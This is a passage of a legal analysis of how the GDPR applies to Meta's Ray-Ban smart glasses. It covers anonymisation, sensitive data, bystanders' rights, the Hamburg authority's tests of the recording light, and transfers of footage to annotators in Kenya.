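None of these rules would apply if the pictures in the queue were anonymous. Meta says it blurs faces to protect privacy, which is a weaker claim than anonymity, and the workers said the blurring sometimes failed. Even when a face is fully blurred, the person may still be identifiable.

Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently, even if nobody learns their names. Data are anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant.

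Footage of a bedroom can be personal data even if the Sama reviewer in Nairobi does not know whose bedroom it is. When a contractor works on a company's behalf, the EDPB assesses whether the data is personal from the company's perspective. If Meta can connect the footage to an account, the footage is personal data for Sama too.

Suppose, then, that Meta had deleted the original and every link to the account. The board offers three tests for what remains. It defines the first and third in the draft itself, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* summarises the second. Applied to two versions of a bedroom picture, they would probably give these results:

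| Test | What it requires | Whole room, face blurred | Picture cropped to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No unique combination of attributes belongs to one person | Fails: few rooms have the same furniture, window and occupant | Passes, unless the pot is very unusual |
| No linkage | Nobody can match the record to data about the same person elsewhere | Fails if the room also appears in a property advert or on social media | Probably passes |
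| No inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person | Fails if someone who knows the room can tell who is undressing in it | Passes |

The room matters because people can be identified through things connected with them, such as a device they use, which is the EDPB's example. A bedroom can also identify the people who sleep there, and a tattoo or the view from the window makes identifying them easier.

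After a failed test, the board still asks who could realistically identify the person. Meta could argue that a reviewer would not know whose bedroom is in the footage, and that a friend who would recognise it will never see the review queue. In one of the board's examples, a research institute uses similar reasoning about a table of medical data and concludes that people who know the patients are extremely unlikely to receive it after a leak.

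The institute in that example has strong technical controls that stop staff from copying the data, and Meta would have to show that Sama had them too. The EDPB tells companies to consider rogue employees and criminals where relevant. It does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, so Sama's non-disclosure agreements would not be enough. A leaked intimate video is also more likely than a leaked medical table to spread online, where a friend or neighbour might see it. The EDPB expects AI agents to make it cheaper to match such material with other sources.

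Scale makes Meta's position worse, because a dataset is anonymous only if anonymisation works for everyone in it. If blurring made 999 of every 1,000 pictures anonymous, a million pictures would still include 1,000 that were not, and Meta would have to treat the whole set as containing personal data unless it handled those 1,000 separately.

Blurring also cannot make processing lawful if it began unlawfully. Anonymising personal data is itself processing, the EDPB points out, so it needs a legal basis and, for special-category data, an exception. Meta may therefore need an exception even to remove the details that Article 9 protects. In practice, an authority is unlikely to punish a company for blurring. When the board weighs legitimate interests, it counts prompt anonymisation, with deletion of the original, in a company's favour.

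### The Malmö picture under Article 9

In the invented example, the partner is undressing beside the window of the wearer's bedroom in the evening. Nudity is not on the list, and nothing sexual is happening. But because the picture comes from the wearer's account, most people would conclude that the two are a couple. If Meta knows the wearer's gender, the picture also suggests the sexual orientation of both. Readers could make a similar deduction from a spouse's name in the Lithuanian case.

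Meta could object that the person might be a sister or a flatmate, but Article 9 applies even if the inference drawn from the picture is wrong. The picture is therefore more likely than not special-category data. A cautious authority might still prefer to decide the case under Article 6, because Meta's position there is weak anyway and the authority would not have to decide how far the Lithuanian judgment reaches.

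If Article 9 does apply, Meta has no exception. The wearer never gave explicit consent to human review, and nobody asked the partner for consent. Meta might rely on the Google ruling for the few seconds it took to name the plant, but hardly for the decision days later to show the picture to a reviewer. Blurring the partner's face does not make them anonymous, because Meta can trace the picture to the wearer's account and from there to the person who shares the bedroom.

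A log showing that a nudity filter had checked this picture and missed the partner would help Meta argue that the failure happened despite its safeguards. But Meta AI had just identified the plant, so its software could probably have located the plant in the picture, and Meta would have to explain why it did not crop the picture to the windowsill.

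## People filmed without knowing it

The partner in the Malmö example is in a worse position than the wearer. The wearer accepted Meta's terms, could have turned off Meta AI and can open the app to see some of what Meta has stored. The partner did not accept any terms and has no account through which Meta could tell them about the picture. The same is true of a dinner guest, a child on a beach or the person in the next seat on a train.

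Bystanders first have to discover that a recording exists. Victims may struggle to prove that someone recorded them, to identify who did it, or to show what happened to the footage (Carey, 2026, *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*). Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, reports two cases in Germany in which someone allegedly used smart glasses to film women secretly, one by the Alster in Hamburg and one at the Munich Oktoberfest. Such recordings end up on Instagram, Facebook or TikTok, where the person filmed might come across them, but that person would not come across footage held in a review queue.

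Smart glasses can also record bystanders who are out of view. The EDPB notes that some have microphones good enough to pick up background conversations that don't involve the wearer. It also expects some people to behave less spontaneously near smart glasses because they cannot rule out being recorded.

### What the Hamburg authority tested

On 10 September 2026, the Hamburg data protection authority published a 53-page report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes the investigation's methods. The authority's staff took apart a pair of glasses, intercepted the companion app's network traffic, examined what the app stored on a phone, and requested the data Meta held. They concentrated on the first-generation Wayfarer, a 2023 model, and compared its recording light with the second generation's.

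The investigators who took the glasses apart learned little about stored pictures. They found a 12-megapixel wide-angle camera, five microphones and 32 gigabytes of memory, but they could not read the memory chip because it had no accessible contact points. Encryption also hid most of the traffic between the app and Meta's servers. They could decrypt only a diagnostic channel, which sent details such as the device model, operating system version and a persistent identifier each time the app synchronised. They therefore could not follow a picture to Meta or to a human reviewer, and their technical findings neither confirm nor refute the Nairobi workers' accounts.

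The investigators found that the app kept a log of each voice command, with the time and the text of the assistant's answer. It also had a database with tables named "face", "face_group", "face_low_confidence_pair" and "face_to_face_group", which suggest a function for sorting pictures by the people in them. The tables were empty, and the investigators found no evidence that the glasses were identifying anyone. The software did detect faces as objects, to cover them with a circle before storing some images locally.

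The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and the magazine WIRED reached a different conclusion about face recognition. According to PPC Land, they reported in June 2026 that the glasses' software included it and that someone could trigger it manually to identify people the glasses had encountered before. Meta changed the software late that month so that this no longer worked. PPC Land's view is that the earlier investigation and this one probably examined different versions. If Meta activated such a function, Article 9 would apply to the facial data.

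The investigators also tested whether ordinary speech could activate the assistant by accident. It responded almost only to the wearer's voice, which they attributed to the placement of the microphones. False activations were rare and came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis". The software could usually detect the mistake and stop recording.

This makes accidental activation a less likely explanation for most of the intimate footage in Nairobi, although a rare error could still produce many recordings across millions of glasses. The simpler explanation, that wearers deliberately asked a question while someone else was in view, now looks stronger.

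### The recording light

Meta relies on a small white light on the frame to warn bystanders. The Hamburg investigators found that its behaviour depends on the model and on what the wearer is doing:

| Use | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Recording video | Alternates between dim and bright | Alternates between off and bright, which is easier to notice |
| Asking Meta AI about the surroundings | Glows dimly | Stays off |

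For an ordinary photo, the first-generation light gives a brighter flash that lasts about a second.

The second row matters most for the Nairobi footage, because a visual query is the best-documented way for a picture from Europe to reach Meta. Meta has said that the light comes on whenever the camera captures an image. But if Hamburg's result is right, the light did not come on for visual queries when the investigators tested the newer model, so bystanders had no signal.

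The investigators found that even when the light was on, it was hard to see outdoors and practically invisible in direct sunlight. Usually only people close to the wearer and looking almost straight at the glasses could notice it. But Nicolaus reports that the authority did not state the distances and angles at which it tested the light. This is a serious gap, because Meta cannot repeat the test and nobody can tell whether "close" means one metre or four.

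Germany's Federal Network Agency, which enforces a ban on everyday-looking devices intended for secret recording, disagrees with Hamburg. It considers the light recognisable and therefore sees no grounds for banning the glasses (Nicolaus, 2026, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*). But the two authorities apply different laws, and a light that is good enough to keep the glasses on sale may still fail to inform a particular person in a crowd.

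Earlier work supports Hamburg's doubts. In 2019, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote that lights and sounds were not effective warnings in crowded public places. In a 2015 laboratory study by Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues, fewer than half of participants noticed a laptop's webcam light while working on the computer, and only about 5% noticed it while doing a task on paper in front of it. A webcam's light is closer and steadier than the one on a stranger's glasses, but the participants, like people in a café, were not expecting to be recorded.

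A wearer can also try to hide the light. Meta's rules forbid this, and the camera is supposed to stop working if the light is covered. The Hamburg investigators bypassed this safeguard with certain stickers and paints that hid the light but let enough daylight reach its sensor. The glasses also checked the sensor only at the start of a video, so a wearer could cover the light a moment later. TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* reports that a firmware update has since fixed the covering problem, but the update does not help bystanders who cannot see the light even when it is uncovered.

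According to Carey, Meta was still citing its filtering and face blurring in August, before the report came out. These measures limit what happens to a picture after it is taken, but they do not make the person in it aware that it exists.

Meta could fairly object that Hamburg drew broad conclusions from a model that was three years old. The newer model's light is better for video, and software updates can change how both models behave. The objection is much weaker for visual queries, because the newer model performed worse on them. Meta could rebut that finding by showing when, if ever, it made the light come on for visual queries, and by giving an authority the results of tests at stated distances, angles and light levels.

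### What people expect from someone wearing glasses

The balancing test for legitimate interests depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026) presents the results of a study of attitudes to smart glasses commissioned by the EDPB. Bruna, a sociologist at the University of Paris-Nanterre, interviewed 22 people between March and August 2026, seven of whom used the glasses. Bruna found most of the users through social media groups about smart glasses, and the others through chains of acquaintances, which brought in rural people and people with less cultural capital.

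Users liked being able to film what they saw without taking out a phone. One was frustrated at having forgotten to bring the glasses on a beach walk, because phone footage seemed a poor substitute. Younger interviewees praised the immersive videos the glasses produce for Instagram and TikTok, even of dull work such as stacking supermarket shelves. Filming without a phone is a problem for everyone else, however, because a raised phone is what warns them that someone is filming.

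Bruna also found that people use the glasses to watch one another and to gather evidence for everyday disputes. Some people without glasses were torn between resisting them and regretting not having had a pair at some point. The roles of observer and observed therefore overlap. Some people also understood the device much better than others, so any warning light is of limited use, because it alerts only those who know what it means.

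The study's 22 interviews can show what kinds of reasons people have, but not how common those reasons are. The users came largely from enthusiast groups, and the interviews began just after the Swedish investigation, which may have made some people more wary. *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom, reports a representative survey of Germans aged 16 and over. It found that 43% had used smart glasses or would like to, but 76% did not want others to record them with such glasses, so at least 19% were in both groups. For 82%, it was important that a recording in progress be clearly marked.

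Bitkom prefers better design and public education to a ban, and it distinguishes between storing an image and merely processing it for a function. This distinction is useful because a stranger loses little privacy if the glasses capture them while translating a menu and Meta immediately deletes the picture. Both are processing under the GDPR, but brief use without storage should weigh less against a company. Meta cannot use this argument for pictures that it kept and showed to annotators.

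### Whether Meta has a legal basis for bystanders' data

Meta cannot use a contract as its legal basis for processing footage of bystanders, because they have no contract with it. That leaves consent and legitimate interests, and the Hamburg authority found that both usually fail.

In its view, the GDPR "generally" does not allow wearers to record people outside their close family and friends, according to MLex. This follows partly from its narrow reading of the household exemption. A wearer who needs consent would have to make sure people understood they would be recorded before it began, for example by announcing it aloud or wearing a visible sign. The wearer would also have to explain that the picture might go to Meta AI and, if training was on, be used to develop Meta's models. Few people would take these steps for a brief use, such as asking for the name of a building.

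The authority thought the bystander's interests would also outweigh the wearer's legitimate interests in most everyday situations, because the glasses can record covertly. It saw a possible exception for visually impaired wearers, who may need the assistant to find their way or recognise objects, and whose cane or guide dog often makes their impairment apparent to others. It still wants each case assessed individually.

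This strict view is least convincing for a brief visual query in public. If a tourist asks about a church while three people are crossing the square, and Meta deletes the picture after answering, the effect on those three people is very small. The authority is right that they had no warning, but the balancing test also takes account of how much the processing affects people.

The authority's case against AI training is much stronger. Bystanders did not supply the data and have no relationship with Meta. They cannot consent to training they do not know about, or meaningfully object to it beforehand. Training may also leave traces of their data that Meta cannot easily remove from the model. The authority distinguished the Cologne ruling of May 2025 because it concerned registered users who, unlike bystanders, had made their posts public, been informed and been given a way to object.

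The authority also concluded that a wearer who leaves AI training on becomes a joint controller with Meta for bystanders' data. This goes further than the Fashion ID judgment, in which the shop's responsibility ended once Facebook had the data. A wearer can perhaps be held responsible for sending Meta the picture, but it is hard to argue that someone who never found the setting jointly determined the purpose of training. Meta needs a legal basis whether or not the wearer shares responsibility.

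Meta's European policy leaves open whether the company trains AI on material from European wearers of the glasses. According to PPC Land, the Hamburg authority treated the AI training that Meta began in May 2025 as covering the glasses, unless the wearer opts out. That makes it more likely that Meta was training on such material before the Swedish investigation. But PPC Land refers to "content and voice interactions", so it still needs to be confirmed separately whether the training included pictures from visual queries.

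The authority concluded that Meta will "usually" lack a legal basis, which leaves room for exceptions. A picture that Meta has cropped to show only a plant, or one with a distant figure whom nobody could recognise, should raise little difficulty. To defend using anything more revealing, Meta would need an assessment that weighed bystanders' interests separately from wearers'. If Meta's assessment mentions only "users", it omits bystanders, who have the strongest objection.

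### When Meta has to tell a bystander

Article 13 requires the controller to inform people at the time of collection, but only when it gets the data directly from them. Article 14 applies when the data come from another source. It gives the controller a reasonable period to inform people, normally up to a month, but the deadline is earlier if it discloses the data to someone else before then.

The Court of Justice dealt with the difference in a case about ticket inspectors in Stockholm. Their employer, the public transport company Storstockholms Lokaltrafik, equipped them with body cameras. The cameras recorded images and sound continuously during a shift (Pingen, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, 2026) and overwrote the recording after one minute unless an inspector saved it (A&O Shearman, *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide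 information*, 2026). The Swedish data protection authority fined the company, partly for not giving passengers enough information. The company argued that it had collected the data indirectly, so Article 14 applied.

On 18 December 2025, the court rejected that argument in case C-422/24. Its press release, *GDPR* (2025), explains that observing someone can count as collecting data directly from them, even if they do nothing and do not know about it. The company therefore had to inform passengers immediately, but it could do so in layers, with the most important information on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easily accessible. The full information includes who the controller is, the purposes and legal basis, who receives the data, how long the controller keeps them, and the rights to access and erasure.

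The ruling clearly applies to a security guard or estate agent who wears smart glasses at work. It is harder to apply to Meta, because an inspector works for the transport company but a wearer is Meta's customer. According to the CJEU, collection is indirect when the controller has no direct contact with the person and gets the data from elsewhere. Meta could argue that its collection is indirect because it has no direct contact with the people filmed and gets the footage from the wearer.

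Whether Article 13 or Article 14 applies probably depends on who controls the capture. If Meta's software triggers a picture in response to a question, Meta is observing the bystander through its own system, much as the transport company did through its cameras, so Article 13 should apply at once. If the wearer records an ordinary video and later gives it to Meta AI, Meta receives it from the wearer, so Article 14 fits better.

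Meta would prefer Article 14 to Article 13 because only Article 14 has an exception for cases where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Meta could truthfully say that it does not know the names of people in the background and should not try to find out. But a company that relies on the exception must still protect those people, including by making the information public. Article 14 also requires Meta to inform people no later than when it first discloses the data to another recipient. A processor counts as a recipient, so the deadline for the Nairobi footage would have arrived by the time Sama received it.

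A better light would not satisfy either article by itself, because it would show people only that a camera is on, not that Meta is the controller or that a contractor may see the picture. Meta would also need a page written for bystanders and a way to let them know it exists. The transport company could put a short notice on an inspector's uniform, but Meta chose an ordinary-looking frame, which has almost no space for one.

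### Access, objection and erasure

A bystander who suspects that Meta has their picture can use the same rights as a wearer. The difficulty is finding the picture. Under Articles 11 and 12, Meta does not have to collect extra data just to identify someone, and it may refuse a request if it shows that it cannot identify the person. The bystander can then supply more information. The results depend heavily on whether they know the wearer:

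| Right | Bystander who knows the wearer | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Possible if the wearer's account and a time lead Meta to the picture | Usually fails |
| Objection | Can work for a picture Meta has found, but hardly for future ones | Usually fails |
| Erasure | Can work for the picture and linked copies; a trained model is harder | Depends on Meta's own checks or an authority's order |

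The right of access comes first because the other two are hard to use without it. Article 15 entitles people to know whether a company holds their data, who has received the data and for what purposes, and to get a copy. A bystander could send Meta a portrait and ask it to look for a match, but Meta would then have to run face recognition on everyone else in its pictures, which would create a much bigger privacy problem than it solved. If Meta has blurred the faces to protect bystanders from reviewers, the search would fail anyway.

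If the bystander gives the wearer's name and the approximate time, Meta can search the wearer's one account, which is safer than searching millions of faces. If the wearer cooperates, the app's log of voice commands could supply the exact time. Meta would still have to protect the wearer's privacy, for instance by giving the bystander a copy that shows no one else. If the wearer refuses to help, Meta has to weigh both people's rights, and it may reasonably fear that a stalker is posing as the person in the footage.

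Bystanders have the same right to object under Article 21 as wearers. PPC Land reports that Meta's objection procedures for third parties do not work retroactively and are considerably more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out. One would expect the opposite, since bystanders have had less chance to protect themselves. Objecting to future pictures is harder still, because Meta would have to recognise the person whenever they appeared, and the person would first have to give Meta their facial data.

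The planned reform of the GDPR would not solve this. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports that EU governments support dropping from the package an unconditional right to object to AI training. The change might matter to wearers, but either version of the right is of little use to bystanders who do not know they were recorded.

Article 17 requires a controller to erase data that it has processed unlawfully or whose use the person has successfully opposed. Meta would also have to tell Sama to delete its copy. It might not have to destroy the whole picture. According to JD Supra, the EDPB's guidance on video surveillance accepts irreversible blurring as erasure of the blurred part. Meta could mask the bystander and leave the wearer's plant visible, but blurring only the face of a naked bystander would not be enough.

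The bystander could also ask the wearer to delete the picture from Meta's systems, but the Hamburg investigators found that this was not simple. The app had no way to delete all chats at once until an update in spring 2026. Even after that, deleting the chats did not remove the same questions from a separate voice log in another menu, and switching off voice storage did not delete older recordings. Meta would have to show whether any of these controls removes a copy in a review queue.

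Data protection authorities can help people who do not know enough to complain. In a 2024 judgment about a Hungarian local council, the Court of Justice held that an authority may order a controller to erase unlawfully processed data even if nobody has asked it to. An authority could therefore order Meta to delete whole categories of pictures, such as those showing naked people, without identifying anyone in them. For strangers who were filmed, such an order is far more realistic than sending individual requests.

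An authority could also test Meta's procedures. One volunteer would wear the glasses and ask them about an object while a second volunteer stood in view. The second volunteer would then ask Meta for access to the picture and for its erasure. If Meta found and deleted the picture when given the wearer's account and the time it was taken, that would be good evidence that the procedures work for people who know the wearer. If Meta replied that it could not identify anyone, although the picture was still linked to the account, it would struggle to justify the refusal.

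### The partner's position in the Malmö example

In the invented example, the partner was undressing beside the window when the wearer asked about the plant. The light probably stayed off if the glasses were second-generation, but would have glowed dimly on a first-generation pair. The glow would be easier to see in a bedroom in the evening than in the street, but someone undressing has little reason to watch it.

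The partner presumably knew that the wearer owned the glasses and that they had a camera, so Meta could argue that a picture was foreseeable. But to expect what happened in this example, the partner would have had to know that asking the glasses about a plant makes them take a photo, that Meta keeps some photos, and that a contractor may look at them. Meta had not explained this clearly even to the wearer.

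Because Meta's software took the picture, Article 13 probably required Meta to inform the partner at that moment. If Article 14 applied instead, Meta had to inform the partner before the picture reached Sama, at the latest. In the example, Meta didn't inform the partner at either point. It cannot blame the wearer, because the household exemption covers the wearer.

Meta's case for relying on legitimate interests is even weaker for the partner than for the wearer. The partner had not asked for anything, did not benefit from the answer and was undressing at home. Even if Article 9 did not apply, the balancing test would very probably favour the partner.

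The partner could exercise their rights unusually easily, but only if they found out about the picture. They know the wearer, the room and perhaps the evening, and the app's log might show the exact time. With those details, Meta should be able to find the picture, provide a copy and have Sama delete its copy. If Meta had separated the picture from the account before sending it for review, it could say that it no longer knew whose it was, but it would have to prove that. A guest in the room would have the same chance if the wearer helped, but someone the glasses had photographed through the window from across the street would probably have no chance of exercising their rights.

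## Sending the footage to Kenya

Under Chapter V of the GDPR, a company that sends personal data outside the European Economic Area must normally keep them protected to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. This requirement applies in addition to the rules on legal basis and sensitive content. If Meta had no right to show a picture to a reviewer in Dublin, it could not lawfully show it to one in Nairobi, however good its contract with the company there.

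### Whether viewing on a screen is a transfer

The GDPR does not define a transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) fill the gap with three conditions, all of which must apply:

1. The GDPR covers the company that provides the data (the exporter) for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the data to a separate controller or processor (the importer), or makes them available to it.
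3. The importer is in a country outside the European Economic Area.

Meta's Irish company meets the first condition because it is established in Dublin. If it let Sama's Nairobi office see pictures from Swedish accounts, it met the other two.

The EDPB counts remote access from outside Europe as a transfer, even if it consists only of "displaying personal data on a screen". One of its examples is a support company abroad that looks at data stored in the EU. This makes sense because a person in Nairobi who can see a picture can describe it, photograph it or hand it to the police, wherever it is stored. Particle.news' *Meta’s Ray‑Ban AI Glasses Under EU Scrutiny After Reports of Human Review* reports that in the Swedish journalists' tests, phones paired with the glasses contacted servers in Sweden and Denmark. Even if Meta stored every European picture on those servers, showing one to a Sama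 annotator in Kenya would still be a transfer.

The second condition excludes a company's own staff. In another of the board's examples, an employee of a Polish company opens its database from a laptop on a business trip. This is not a transfer because the employee is part of the company. The Nairobi annotators worked for Sama, so Meta can't use this exception.

Meta might argue instead that wearers send their pictures straight to its American company. The EDPB accepts that there is no transfer when people give their own data directly to a company abroad, as when an Italian customer orders a dress from a foreign website. But if the website passes the order to a processor outside the European Economic Area, that second step is a transfer. At best, the argument would exempt sending the footage to California, and sending it on to Nairobi would still fall under Chapter V. The argument also conflicts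 with Meta's policy, which names the Irish company as controller.

### Directly to Sama or through the United States

Meta's Irish company could have given Sama access to the pictures directly, or it could have passed them to Meta Platforms, Inc. in California, which then gave Sama access. Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the second route may also have involved a Sama company in California passing the work to one in Nairobi. That would have been a further transfer, because the EDPB treats companies in the same group as potentially separate controllers or processors.

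Meta's public documents support Dublin as the starting point but do not show which route the footage takes from there. The Data Act disclosure refers to sharing information and infrastructure among Meta companies. The Decoder quotes Meta's explanation that it transfers, stores and processes data globally because it "is a company that operates globally". Both statements fit the American route slightly better, as does the fact that Meta runs much of its AI development from California, but all of this would also be true if the Irish company had hired Sama directly. The former content moderators suing in Kenya have named both Meta companies as defendants, so their lawsuit does not indicate the route either. The contract with Sama should settle the question, as should the record of processing required by Article 30, which has to identify the countries that receive the data.

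In May 2023 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States without sufficient protection. Two months later the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. Meta Platforms, Inc. has joined, so if its certification covers data from the glasses, Meta can send the footage to California without further safeguards.

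That does not make Kenya adequate. Article 44 also applies to onward transfers from one country outside the EU to another, and the framework requires an American company to bind its contractors to the same level of protection. Meta's Irish company cannot pass the responsibility along the chain either, because the EDPB says that a controller remains responsible, and possibly liable, when its processor exports the data. According to The Decoder, Petra Wierup, a lawyer at the Swedish authority IMY, told the Swedish journalists that if Meta is the controller, the protection has to extend to subcontractors in other countries without becoming weaker.

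### The adequacy talks with Kenya

Kenya had no adequacy decision in January 2026, the month of the Malmö example, and still had none at the end of November. Talks on one began in May 2024. Šimek announced them for the EU as the first of their kind in Africa, in *Opening remarks* to a conference of African data protection authorities in Nairobi. In June 2026 the European Commission said it wanted to finish the talks as soon as possible, according to CADE's *EU and Kenya expand digital partnership with connectivity and data investments*.

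On 16 November 2026, the EU's justice commissioner and Kenya's Data Commissioner announced progress towards an arrangement in which each side would recognise the other's data protection (McGrath and Kassait, *Joint press statement*, 2026). Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) reports that the technical negotiations had ended but the arrangement had yet to be formally adopted. On 27 November, Musoba wrote in *Kenya and EU Advance Data-Transfer Pact* (2026) that companies could not yet treat it as complete.

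The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* lists four steps for adopting an adequacy decision: the Commission proposes it, the EDPB gives an opinion, representatives of the EU countries approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts the decision. This can take months. South Korea's talks ended in March 2021, and its decision followed that December.

An adequacy decision would let companies send data to Kenya without extra safeguards, but only data within its scope. The EU's decision on Canada, for instance, covers only commercial organisations. A decision on Kenya would also not apply to earlier transfers, so Meta could not use one made in 2027 to justify sending the footage that Sama's annotators saw in 2025. Meta could still cite it as evidence. If the Commission finds in 2027 that Kenyan law offers protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, and the law has not changed much since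 the transfers, Meta can more plausibly say that a careful exporter would have reached the same view earlier.

Because Kenya had no adequacy decision, Meta needed contractual protections to transfer data there, as Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches* pointed out in March. The lack of a decision did not make the transfers unlawful. Most countries have none, and European companies send data to many of them every day.

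### Standard contractual clauses

Article 46 lists the alternatives to an adequacy decision. Large groups often use binding corporate rules, but those work within a group of companies and would not have covered an outside contractor like Sama. The usual choice for a contractor is the standard contractual clauses, which the Commission published in their current form in June 2021. The parties may add to them but may not weaken them. There are four modules, and the right one depends on the roles of the two companies:

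| Link in the chain | Roles | What could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Ireland to Sama in Nairobi | Controller to processor | Module two |
| Meta Ireland to Meta Platforms, Inc. | Controller to processor | The EU-US framework, or module two |
| Meta Ireland to Meta Platforms, Inc., if the American company decides on the training itself | Controller to controller | The EU-US framework, or module one |
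| Meta Platforms, Inc. to Sama, on Meta Ireland's behalf | Processor to sub-processor | Module three, or a contract that meets the framework's terms for onward transfers |
| Sama in San Francisco to Sama in Nairobi | Between sub-processors | Module three, or the same duties passed on by contract |

Module four, for a processor that sends data back to a controller abroad, is irrelevant here.

Modules two and three repeat much of what Article 28 requires of any contract with a processor, and add terms for dealing with a foreign state. Both companies must warrant that they have no reason to believe local law will prevent the importer from keeping its promises. They must record the assessment behind that warranty and show it to an authority on request. If the Kenyan police or intelligence service demanded footage, Sama would have to notify the exporter if the law allowed, check whether the demand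 was legal, challenge it if there were good grounds, and hand over as little as possible.

The people in the footage can enforce many of these terms in an EU court, although they never signed them. They can also ask for a copy of the clauses, with business secrets blacked out. A Swedish wearer could therefore ask Meta for the clauses that covered its reviewers in Kenya. The wearer could then check whether the clauses use the right module and whether the annex mentions intimate footage, since the annex must describe the data and any extra protection for sensitive data.

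The standard clauses do not cover every transfer. According to the Commission, as quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, companies may use them only if the GDPR does not already apply to the importer's processing under Article 3(2), the rule for foreign companies that serve or monitor people in the EU. This should not be a problem for Meta's Irish company. But if the Californian company were the controller, and Sama's labelling were part of its service to Europeans, the GDPR might apply to Sama directly, which would rule out the standard clauses. The EDPB noted in 2023 that the Commission was preparing another set for this situation. In the meantime, a company could write its own clauses and ask an authority to approve them.

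A company cannot simply transfer data without a valid instrument. Uber stopped using standard clauses for drivers' data in 2021, partly because of this gap, and the Dutch authority fined it €290 million in 2024 for sending those data to the United States without one.

### Why consent does not fit

Article 49 allows some transfers without an adequacy decision or safeguards. One ground is the person's explicit consent, given after the company has told them about the risks of such a transfer. The provision suits someone who asks a travel agent to send their passport details to a small hotel abroad.

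The EDPB's 2018 guidelines on Article 49 treat these grounds as exceptions that a company must not rely on routinely. Labelling footage from the glasses was routine production work at Sama, so consent would be a strange basis for the transfers even if Meta had explicitly asked wearers about sending footage to Kenya. As under Article 9, a wearer's consent would also not cover anyone else in the footage.

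The ground for transfers necessary for a contract doesn't fit, since a wearer who asks the glasses to name a plant gets the answer whether or not anyone in Nairobi sees the picture. Another ground covers a company's compelling legitimate interests, but the company has to notify the authority, and the transfer must be a one-off concerning a limited number of people, which a stream of customers' pictures is not.

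### Assessing Kenyan law and practice

Signing the standard clauses is not enough, because a contract between Meta and Sama does not bind the Kenyan state. The Court of Justice recognised this limit of such clauses in Schrems II in July 2020. Max Schrems had complained that Facebook's Irish company sent his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The court struck down Privacy Shield, the adequacy arrangement then in force, because American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective remedy against it. It upheld the standard clauses but required exporters to check the law of each destination and to stop the transfer if they could not ensure protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU.

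This check is called a transfer impact assessment. The EDPB's Recommendations 01/2020, finalised in June 2021, explain how to do one. The exporter maps the transfer, chooses an instrument, examines the destination's law and practice, adds protective measures if it finds a problem, and repeats the assessment from time to time. An assessment for Sama would have had to cover at least four issues.

**The data protection law.** Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles the GDPR in its principles, legal grounds and individual rights. It applies to companies that process data in Kenya, whatever the nationality of the people concerned, so it covered the footage at Sama. Its list of sensitive data includes some items the European list lacks, such as property details and marital status. In Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*, Kassait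 says the Act largely mirrors the GDPR, leaving few areas to examine. Kassait had an interest in saying so, but the outcome of the talks supports the claim. The penalties are much lower, though, and would hardly worry Meta. The maximum is five million shillings, roughly €33,000, or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is less.

Kassait also stressed that adequacy depends on an independent authority. The president appoints the Data Commissioner, with parliament's approval, for a single six-year term. The commissioner therefore doesn't have to please the government to be reappointed, but the government could still exert influence through its choice of commissioner. Capital FM described Kassait as the outgoing commissioner in November, so the successor's record matters too.

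The office also promotes the industry that it supervises. The subtitle of the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Data Without Borders* (2026) is about how data flows can "power Kenya's economic growth". The EU co-financed that publication, so it is poorly placed to object to this aim. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) opens with a more troubling account, in which Meta's contractor took its problem to the president after former moderators sued it. This suggests that outsourcing firms have access to the top of government, although the case was a labour dispute and does not prove that anyone pressured the data regulator. The regulator's handling of a complaint about the glasses, described in TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta's smart glasses footage investigated*, will be better evidence of its independence than either of these.

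Kenya is most likely to fall short on state access to data. The constitution protects everyone's privacy, and the intelligence service generally needs a High Court warrant. But the Data Protection Act has a broad exemption for processing that is necessary for national security or the public interest. The British group Privacy International reported in 2017 that Kenya's intelligence service had direct access to telephone networks and shared what it found with police units, outside the legal procedure. That report is old and concerned phone calls. Nobody has alleged that the Kenyan state asked Sama for footage.

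Under the final version of the EDPB's recommendations, an exporter may go ahead with a transfer despite a problematic law if it has no reason to believe that the authorities will apply the law to these data in practice, and can document why. Meta could argue that no spy agency cares about footage of flower pots in Malmö. That argument is good for such footage, but weaker for transcripts in which people talk about protests, or for a sex clip that someone could use for blackmail. It would be risky to apply it to footage of the home of a Kenyan dissident living in Sweden.

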